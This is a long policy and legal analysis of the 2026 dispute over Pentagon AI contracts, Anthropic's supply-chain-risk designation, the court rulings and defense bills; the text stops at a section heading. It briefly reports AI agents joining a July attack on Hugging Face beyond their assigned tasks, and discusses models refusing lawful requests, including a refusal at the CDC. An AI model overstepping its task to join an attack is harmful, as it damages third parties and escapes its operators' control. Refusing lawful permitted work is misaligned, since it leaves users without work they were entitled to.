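On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the startup Reflection. It added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The companies' systems will run on Impact Level 6 networks, which hold secret information, and on the more highly classified Level 7. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) notes that the Pentagon wanted several suppliers to avoid being locked in to one. Anthropic's model was at first the only one available on classified networks, according to a New York Times story in the Miami Herald, which also reports that the new suppliers accepted the "any lawful use"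 standard that Anthropic had resisted.

Trump's directive of 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), went further. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agency heads must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the directive's policies, as far as the law permits. This covers subcontractors too. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to the White House within 30 days.

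CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reads the directive as an order to drop companies that repeatedly limit government use. The administration probably intended that, but the text is less clear. A supplier could prevent use with a remote off switch, but a contract term wouldn't physically prevent anything, and the directive doesn't explicitly bar suppliers from asking for one.

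### How a supplier limits use

Suppliers have four main ways to limit what a customer does with a model, and these differ in how well they remain effective once the model is moved to a classified network.

If a customer breaks a contract term, the supplier can stop work or sue. A usage policy, which is a supplier's general list of prohibited uses, binds the military only if the contract includes it. If the contract also lets the supplier rewrite that policy at any time, the supplier could change the terms of the deal after signing it.

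Developers create trained refusals by rewarding the model during training for declining certain requests, so it declines them without anyone at the company watching. A supplier that runs a model on its own servers can also filter requests, suspend an account or replace the model overnight.

Classified networks have no connection to the public internet. The table assumes that the government or a contractor runs the servers there.

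| Type of limit | On the supplier's own servers | On an isolated classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The supplier can check usage records for a breach | The term still applies, but the supplier may never learn of a breach |
| Usage policy | The supplier can revise it for all customers | Only the rules written into the contract count |
| Trained refusals | The supplier can add or remove them by retraining | They stay in the delivered version unless someone retrains it or gets round them |
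| Filters, updates and shutdown | The supplier controls all three | The supplier can offer or withhold a new version, and the government decides whether to install it |

In its court case over the designation, Anthropic said it could not alter Claude or switch it off on these networks. A supplier keeps more control if it operates the classified service itself or has staff with security clearances who can see how the customer uses the model. It has the least control over an open-weight model, such as Reflection's, because the customer can retrain it.

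Suppose Larkfield delivers Heron to a classified network under a contract that prohibits attacks without human approval. An analyst asks Heron to rank 200 vehicles by how likely they are to be missile launchers. The Pentagon complies with the contract if an officer then studies the list and picks the targets, but breaches it if the list goes straight to a group of armed drones. Heron receives the same request in both cases, so it can't be trained to refuse only the prohibited use. Larkfield can't see what happened to the list either. Limits on autonomous weapons therefore depend heavily on the customer's honesty, whatever terms the supplier puts in the contract.

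### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's argument rests on who is accountable for the use of force. Voters choose the president and Congress, Congress writes the laws, and officers who break those laws can face a court-martial, but nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive. In a statement to NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon said responsibility for lawful use lies with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". If a company can use its rules to overrule a lawful order, the people accountable for an operation no longer fully control it.

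The practical worry is that a model could refuse a lawful request in the middle of an operation. For example, a ship's crew might ask Heron to sort incoming missiles from decoys. If Heron were trained to refuse requests that look like target selection, it might refuse this one, even though the request is lawful and defensive. The crew would then have perhaps a minute to find another way. Some mistakes of this kind are inevitable because a model's response depends mostly on the text it is given. The problem grows with eight suppliers, because an officer can't be expected to remember eight lists of prohibited uses.

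This is a strong argument against trained refusals in military systems and against a supplier's power to shut those systems off, but a weaker one against contract terms. A clause prohibiting the surveillance of Americans can't make a missile defense system freeze. A supplier also can't cut off a model that already runs on an isolated network, although it can refuse to provide the next version. Because models improve quickly, that refusal would hurt the Pentagon within months, but the Pentagon would have time to buy from another supplier.

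Anthropic's defenders can add that companies ordinarily choose what they sell. If the Pentagon dislikes one supplier's terms, it can go to a competitor, as it did in May. This argument was less convincing in January, when the Pentagon had no other frontier model on its classified networks. It would also fail if every leading developer insisted on the same limit, because together they would be setting the country's military policy, even if each had acted within its rights.

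### Anthropic's case

Anthropic objects to the two uses for different reasons, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in a public statement in February 2026. He objected to autonomous weapons because he considered current frontier models too unreliable to run them. He did not oppose such weapons in principle, and wrote that they might prove critical to national defense. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability, and that as far as the company knew, its two limits had not held up military use of its models.

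The scale of autonomous weapons makes small error rates dangerous. Suppose a model identifies military vehicles correctly 99 times in 100. An officer who checks ten of its answers a day will catch a mistake about every ten days and can learn what causes the mistakes. If 5,000 drones each pick a target with the same model in one hour, about 50 will attack the wrong thing before anyone has reviewed the first strike. The drones will also tend to make the same errors, so if one mistakes a type of school bus for a troop carrier, every other drone that encounters that type probably will too.

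The July attack on Hugging Face gives this argument some support, because OpenAI's agents joined it while recognizing that it was outside their tasks. But those were general-purpose agents in a hacking test, and a weapon would normally use a much narrower system that its makers had tested for one job. The Pentagon can also fairly ask that AI be compared with people, who misidentify targets too. A developer's warning about its own model deserves a lot of weight, since the developer knows the model best. That doesn't settle whether the warning should bind the customer, and the directive of 5 June itself requires military AI to be reliable and controllable.

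Anthropic's argument about surveillance gets stronger as models improve, because it doesn't rely on models making mistakes. Amodei pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of a person's whole life. The expense of such profiling used to protect people even where the law did not. If an analyst needs two hours per person, profiling a million people would take 1,000 analysts working for a year. If a model can do it for 50 cents per person, the same job would cost $500,000.

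The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was illegal anyway. If so, Anthropic's clause would have restricted the Pentagon very little in practice, and the Pentagon objected mainly on principle. But the reply holds only if everything Anthropic wanted to prevent is illegal, which is doubtful.

### Limits that other suppliers kept

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work in late February and published parts of it. The company said it would not support the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It also said that the models would run only in the cloud, that it would keep control of its safety filters, and that OpenAI staff with security clearances would stay involved.

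The contract language was looser than that list. It allowed "all lawful purposes" and barred the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon could therefore change the limit by rewriting its own policy. OpenAI said the contract fixed the relevant rules as they stood when it signed, which would guard against such changes if a court agreed.

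After criticism, OpenAI announced new wording in early March that bars intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. The Pentagon therefore accepted a surveillance clause from OpenAI close to the one it had refused from Anthropic, possibly because OpenAI framed its limits as a reading of existing law. That framing would have let the Pentagon sign without conceding that a supplier could add restrictions beyond the law.

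The June directive is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to keep control of its safety filters, unless the government has to approve every change to them. The directive tells agencies to make sure that no company can block a request on a military system, and a supplier that runs the system's filters presumably can.

Google has moved in the opposite direction from Anthropic. In February 2025 it removed from its AI principles a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Its classified agreement allows "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters story carried by Hiru News, *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*. The Pentagon described the May agreements as being for "lawful operational use".

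### What the law already requires

The main disagreement is whether existing law prevents the uses that Anthropic fears. If it did, Anthropic's extra limits would be redundant and allowing "any lawful use" would be harmless, but the law restricts less than that phrase suggests.

The main rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last rewrote in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik and colleagues, citing Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, explain that this doesn't require a person to control the weapon by hand. Someone may assess the area, decide to launch, and leave the weapon to operate alone. Senior officials must approve a system before formal development and again before its use in operations, but the deputy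 secretary can waive this review for an "urgent military need".

The directive therefore allows some weapons that Anthropic's terms would have excluded. It is also only a policy, which the secretary of defense can change. The June directive ordered an update by 3 September 2026 and yearly reviews after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, warned Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and allies, and asked what would protect them if the new version cut testing short or reduced the role of commanders' judgment. Congress has mostly asked to be kept informed. Under earlier defense acts, the Pentagon must notify Congress within 30 days of a waiver, brief it within 30 days of any change to the directive, and report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves.

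The definition of an autonomous weapon is also unsettled. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and chooses what to strike should count as a weapon system, just as the drone that delivers the explosive does. A language model is far more likely to help select targets in this way than to steer a missile. If Heron recommends 300 targets an hour and an officer approves each one, the officer has formally made every decision, but with an average of only 12 seconds for each. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favors tightening the current definitions instead of replacing them. Under either approach, someone must still decide how much thought an officer has to give each target before approving it.

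Surveillance law also has a gap for data the government buys. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company. But apps and data brokers sell similar records, and in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for data it bought. The House passed a bill in 2024 that would have required a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

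So the June directive's ban on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" covers only what other law already forbids. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the directive of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. That is harsh, since the directive makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties. But the law permits the purchase of location records, so this accountability won't stop an agency from feeding those records to a model.

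On surveillance, Anthropic has the better argument about what the law covers. The weapons question is closer because the Pentagon has a detailed review process, though its leaders can waive or rewrite it. Neither point settles who should fill the gaps in the law, since the Pentagon can accept that they exist and still say that Congress should fill them.

### Proposals in Congress

Several Democratic senators proposed to do that in June 2026. The most influential bill came from Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island. U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) would tell the Pentagon to use as much AI as practicable, while prohibiting three uses:

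- deciding to launch a nuclear weapon
- monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting people in the United States without a warrant
- using lethal force through autonomous weapons without "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The surveillance ban applies "regardless of the origin of the data used", which seems aimed at purchased records. But it exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". If buying location data is lawful, the Pentagon could argue that the exemption covers it, and the ban would then add little to existing law. The ban binds only the secretary of defense, so it covers the NSA but not the FBI or the immigration agencies.

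The clause on lethal force has a similar weakness, since it borrows its standard from Directive 3000.09. The bill would still make that standard harder to abandon, because Hegseth can rewrite a directive but not a statute. It would also require that operators be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended or illegal ways. A weapon that nobody continuously monitors would be exempt from the review and oversight rules if the secretary found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defense committee objected within 30 days. The sponsors' summary, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026), describes the manual override as necessary until AI systems are about as reliable as crewed ones. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons would stop applying at roughly the same point.

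The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of this text into its draft of the annual defense authorization bill, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft would require fail-safe mechanisms, records of how a system selects targets, and a central register of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions, although the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The draft's protections for people in the United States are less specific than those in rival Democratic bills. It also leaves out a ban proposed by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons.

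The House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and require the new policy to identify the commanders responsible for authorizing, supervising and stopping the use of force. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate draft goes much further but doesn't address the existing waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still use it to skip the review.

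Limits set by statute would apply to every model, including open-weight ones and any that the government builds itself. A clause in Anthropic's contract covers only Claude, and the Pentagon can avoid it by using another model. A statute would also answer the Pentagon's objection to unelected executives setting the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* cites the group's own poll, in which 75 percent of Americans agreed that decisions on lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. This suggests that most Americans don't want to leave such decisions entirely to machines, but the Pentagon also says it wants human judgment, and the poll doesn't measure how much the public would require.

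The full House had passed its version by mid-October, when Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) compared it with the Senate committee's. The Senate bill had stalled on 14 July, when a motion to begin debate won 50 votes to 46 but needed 60 (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). A new House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 8 December. It seems to be the negotiated version, since it refers to a joint explanatory statement. The Senate committee's limits can become law this year only if they are in the text that both chambers pass before 3 January.

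## Whether a supplier's limits on use make it a security risk

A supplier that insists on stricter limits than the law sets can lose more than one contract. In March 2026 the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred the company from Pentagon work as a contractor or subcontractor. Anthropic challenged the designation in two federal courts on largely the same facts, winning in San Francisco in August and losing in Washington in September.

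### From the ultimatum to the removal order

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two made an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon identified no supply-chain risk from the company before 2 March 2026. In the autumn of 2025, officials asked Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

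Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because a department that needs Claude enough to compel its supply would have difficulty arguing that it is too risky to keep.

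Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing his department to designate the company a security risk. He added that no business working with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped a uniform manufacturer from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

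The paperwork came afterwards. On Monday 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic and who is now a vice chair of the SI Force, wrote a four-page memo setting out the risk. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days at most, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the Washington court's opinion. (The California order dates the memo 5 March.)

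### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth used two statutes at once. They look alike, but small differences in wording turned out to matter a great deal.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defense act that Congress passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage an information technology product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
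| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice | To committees of Congress, with a discussion of the less intrusive measures considered | To the supplier, with a chance to respond before the decision. An urgent national security interest can delay this |
| Where a supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of notice |

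There were two cases because the two laws have different rules on which courts can hear challenges, as the last row shows. Section 4713 sends challenges straight to the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit and bars every other court from hearing them. Section 3252 has no such clause, so Anthropic could bring its challenge under that section before a trial judge in San Francisco, where the company is based. It filed both cases on 9 March.

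Early rulings left Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk in effect under one law but blocked under another. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the § 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage military purchasing during an active conflict.

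### How the D.C. Circuit majority reasoned

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit rejected all of Anthropic's claims, which concerned the statute, the procedure and the First Amendment. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the 25 September opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

Anthropic had argued that § 4713 targets hostile states and other bad actors, so a supplier without ill intent can't be a supply-chain risk. Katsas disagreed, based on the verbs in the definition. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that he read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". Neither meaning requires malice or secrecy, so on this reading what Anthropic does to its product can make the company a supply-chain risk, whatever its reasons.

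Katsas then applied those meanings to Claude. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into the model to prevent certain tasks, and more than once these had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract's prohibitions covered a military operation then under way overseas had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Katsas thought this was "ample support" for finding a risk, especially since courts owe the Pentagon extra deference on national security judgments.

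The majority held that Anthropic had received due process because the Pentagon promptly told it of the exclusion and the reasons, then gave it a fair chance to contest them. Section 4713 allows notice after the decision in urgent cases. The urgency here is questionable, since the Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude and was still negotiating with Anthropic the day after the determination. The government can fairly answer that excluding Claude quickly stops contractors from building it into new systems, while removing it slowly avoids disrupting systems that already use it.

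The First Amendment claim failed because the majority saw the case as a contract dispute. In its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the department considered essential, not for publicly supporting AI regulation. A government that needs a product for all lawful purposes can turn down a seller that won't provide it on those terms, whatever the seller has said in public.

The majority accepted the Pentagon's worry about models failing during operations. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the oral argument in May, Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

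That description fits every large language model, so it can't explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other models. Trained refusals are a better reason, because suppliers differ in what they train their models to refuse. But the two bans at issue were contract terms, and the version of Claude built for national security customers had no mechanism for enforcing them.

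### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson based her dissent only on the definition of a supply-chain risk. If the definition requires hostile intent, the designation is invalid and the court doesn't need to decide the constitutional questions.

She applied the same rules for reading statutes to the same list of verbs. In her view, the list describes "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", and Anthropic had done nothing deceptive, since it wrote its limits into a contract and argued for them openly.

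Henderson also used the history of the act, which she read as showing that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" in the supply chain. Frazier (2026) makes a similar criticism in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, arguing that the majority turned to a dictionary for key parts of its ruling although Congress's own words describe different threats.

Her third point was that, under what she called a "sterilized definition", a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating the product. A law about risk should help officials separate suppliers who might do harm from those who probably won't. On the majority's reading, a supplier with an enforceable limit meets the definition on the day it signs the contract, without officials having to predict whether it will do harm.

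The act's text partly supports each side. Congress wrote "an adversary" in 2010 and chose the broader "any person" in 2018, which supports Katsas's reading. The act also attaches "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, and the word would be unnecessary if all of them already implied malice. On the other side, courts usually read a catch-all phrase in light of the items before it, and those items include sabotage, which is always deliberate.

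Henderson has the better argument, mainly because the majority defines "manipulate" so broadly. Every company skillfully arranges, operates or controls the design of its own product, so the definition excludes only companies that don't prohibit anything. Nearly all software licences prohibit something.

### The finding of retaliation in California

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had ruled for Anthropic four weeks earlier, on 27 August. Her order is broader than the Washington opinion because it also covers Trump's ban and Hegseth's instruction to military contractors.

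To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government did not dispute that its actions would discourage speech, but it argued that statements tied to a contract negotiation aren't protected. Lin rejected that argument because Amodei had been discussing how far the government should go in using AI, which is a matter of public concern.

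Most of her evidence on motive came from the officials' own words. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Michael's memo, the only analysis behind the designation, repeatedly cited the company's public statements. It listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons that a manageable business dispute had become an unacceptable threat. That passage seriously weakens the government's case, because a company's criticism in the press doesn't make its software easier to sabotage.

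The government replied that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused the terms without saying anything publicly. Lin disagreed, partly because the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone in the Pentagon calling them a risk. She also cited a government filing that said officials feared secret changes to Claude regardless of what the contract allowed, which she took as a concession that accepting the terms would not have prevented the designation. This second reason is less convincing, because Hegseth had told Amodei on 24 February that the company would face designation if it did not agree, so agreeing would presumably have avoided it. When Lin asked at the hearing whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

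Lin also found that Anthropic should have received notice before the Pentagon acted, because the company could have corrected a basic mistake. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. The government did not dispute that Anthropic can't access an installed model, or that the Pentagon tests every new version first. Michael repeated the warning in a sworn statement on 17 March but left it out of his next one a week later. The government then argued that a future version might arrive already "poisoned".

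The designation also failed under § 3252. Lin read that law as aimed at hidden sabotage, whereas Anthropic had openly stated its position on contract terms. She also found procedural faults. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company. The statute requires the letters to congressional committees to discuss less intrusive measures, but Hegseth's six identical letters did not discuss any.

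Officials' later behaviour also made Lin doubt that they really feared sabotage. Besides Michael's "very close" email, she cited news reports that the NSA, a Pentagon agency, had begun using Mythos in April.

The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. The company lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also said that the Pentagon may stop buying from Anthropic and choose another supplier whenever it likes.

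### Where the rulings conflict

The two decisions can technically both be right about what counts as a supply-chain risk, because they interpret different statutes, one covering risks from "any person" and the other only those from "an adversary". Their reasoning still conflicts, since Lin treated the supplier's openness about its limits as central and Katsas treated it as irrelevant.

Both courts examined the decision that Hegseth signed on 3 March, and they disagree about why he made it. Katsas attributed it to the refused contract term, and Lin attributed it to the public criticism. Lin was also judging two much harsher measures, which may explain part of the disagreement. A government might retaliate against a critic by banning it from all federal business and still have a legitimate reason to keep the critic's product out of military systems. But the harsher measures don't explain all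 of the disagreement, because Lin held that the designation itself was retaliation.

Katsas and Lin each have one good piece of evidence that the other struggles to explain. Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas, because it tied the designation to the contract term two days before Amodei publicly refused. Lin has the memo, in which officials complained about the press, though they had no need to if they cared only about the term. Hegseth may well have been motivated by both the contract term and the company's speech. If so, the outcome depends on whether he would also have designated a supplier that refused quietly. Nobody can test that directly, but the government has to prove it once a company shows that its speech was a substantial reason for the designation, and the evidence Lin described falls far short of that.

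The courts also disagree on when the government must give notice. The majority accepted notice after the decision, while Lin held that the Constitution required it beforehand because the government had shown no urgency. She drew on the D.C. Circuit's own 18 August ruling that the Pentagon should have let Hesai, a Chinese technology company, respond before listing it as a "Chinese military company". The government's best answer is that American forces were using Claude during an active conflict, which made delay more dangerous. Without a reason like this, it is hard to see why an American supplier should get less warning than a Chinese one.

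The two courts also describe some of the facts differently. Lin's order discusses one case in which Claude refused government requests, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The dispute over the overseas operation began when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

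Neither court has to follow the other. Appeals from Lin's rulings go to the Ninth Circuit, which had paused the government's appeal of her March order until the Washington court ruled. If the circuits disagree, the Supreme Court is more likely to take the case. Meanwhile, the § 4713 exclusion keeps Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts, but Lin's ruling protects its business with other agencies and with contractors' civilian operations.

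### An ordinary limit under the majority's rule

The majority's rule is easier to judge when the supplier has no views about war or AI. Suppose Larkfield also sells the Pentagon a weather program. The contract's only limit on use is that pilots may not connect the program to an automatic landing system, because Larkfield has never tested it for that.

If the program has a lock that blocks the connection, Larkfield "controls" how its product operates and "declines to allow" a function. Larkfield therefore meets the majority's definition, even though the lock is there to prevent crashes.

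If the ban is only in the contract, Larkfield has a better defense, because a contract term doesn't alter the software. Katsas relied on restrictions trained into the model as well as the contract, so his opinion doesn't clearly cover this case. But the statute covers what a supplier might do, and the Pentagon could argue that Larkfield might build the ban into the next version of the software. A court that defers to the Pentagon on security risks would probably accept that argument.

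The rule could even cover ordinary terms such as an expiry date. If a licence ends on 31 December and the program then stops working, the supplier is declining to allow its use after that date.

The definition therefore gives suppliers little protection, and they have to rely mostly on the required findings. For the weather program, buying a different program for landings is an obvious less intrusive measure, so a court that took the requirement about such measures seriously would rule for Larkfield. But in Anthropic's case, the majority upheld the exclusion even though the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the handover.

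The government told Lin that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Claude out of its subcontractors' products. She replied that Michael's memo did not mention this, and that existing rules already restrict most subcontracts above $45,000 with companies the government has formally barred. Those rules make an exception for commercial off-the-shelf products, so the government may be right about some uses of Claude.

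A defense secretary is very unlikely to exclude Larkfield over a landing system. The greater danger is in negotiations, because once the law lets officials designate almost any supplier with a firm condition as a security risk, they can mention that power whenever they want the condition dropped, as Hegseth did in February. Larkfield might then remove a sensible safety limit to protect the rest of its military business.

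### What contractors have to do

The designation worries companies outside the dispute between Hegseth and Amodei. A contractor that uses Claude to write code, search documents or run a help desk has to work out which of these uses count as Pentagon work.

Writing for Anthropic, Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. After the April ruling, MeriTalk similarly reported that contractors can't use Anthropic's models on defense contracts. But after the September decision, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

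This caution can make financial sense even where the law doesn't require it. A contractor might save $2 million a year by using Claude on civilian projects and earn $90 million a year from the Pentagon. If keeping Claude creates even a 3 percent chance of losing the Pentagon work, perhaps because an engineer pastes military code into it by mistake, the expected loss is $2.7 million, which is more than the contractor saves by using Claude.

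Some companies reacted this way in the spring. Before Lin's first order, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons. Trade associations told Lin that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it half or all of its defense-related revenue, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing, but by then Lin had suspended most of the measures.

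CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, fears that the D.C. Circuit has turned a protection against foreign spying into a way for the government to force terms on its suppliers. CCIA isn't neutral, since it had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, but its members would be subject to the rule. A small software company with one military customer can't spend months in an appeals court, so it may prefer not to sell to the Pentagon at all. That would leave the military with fewer products to choose from.

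In a brief filed in May, the government told the D.C. Circuit that Hegseth had acted well within his discretion under the statute and had not retaliated, as Setty (2026) reported for Law360. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in that court. In a statement from the institute, he accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that it can't expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

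Thayer's principle is reasonable, and it supports a decision to stop buying Claude. It gives weaker support to the designation, which also stops other companies from using Claude in their Pentagon work. That includes tasks that neither of Anthropic's bans affects, such as checking the invoices on a defense contract.

### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either before the same three judges or before the full court ("en banc"). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarizes the petition. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary and other officials "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

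Anthropic also contends that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent, with the circuit's own earlier rulings and with Lin's. A conflict within the circuit is a standard reason for the full court to step in, and the August decision on Hesai looks like a promising example of such a conflict. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* also reports the company's warning that American businesses now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The weather program suggests that this warning is only slightly exaggerated.

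The Pentagon declined to comment, and no government response to the rehearing petition had appeared by 14 October. The lack of a response means little, because federal rules don't let the other side answer a rehearing petition unless the court requests it. Courts ordinarily request an answer before granting a petition, so a request would be the first sign that the judges were interested.

In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full D.C. Circuit reversed panel rulings that had favored the executive. These cases show that the court is willing to overrule its panels on such questions, but they are a small sample of cases that turned out one way. Estimating Anthropic's chances would also require knowing how many similar petitions the court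 refused, and full courts refuse the great majority. The split vote, the clash with Lin and the breadth of the majority's definition make this petition stronger than most.

The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November. A majority of the court's active judges would have to vote to grant it. Even then, unless the judges suspended the designation, it would keep Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts while the full court heard the case. If they refuse to rehear the case, Anthropic will have 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to take it.

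## Whether the voluntary system is voluntary, and what the law lets the government require

Hegseth designated Anthropic a security risk after the company refused his terms, and every other developer could see the consequences of refusing. That makes it harder to judge how freely a company acts when it agrees to a government request. Order 14409 bars reading its section on frontier models as authority for licensing. Yet in June 2026 alone, officials forced two Anthropic models off the market, asked OpenAI to hold back a model, and decided who could use Mythos 5 first.

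### The request to restrict GPT-5.6

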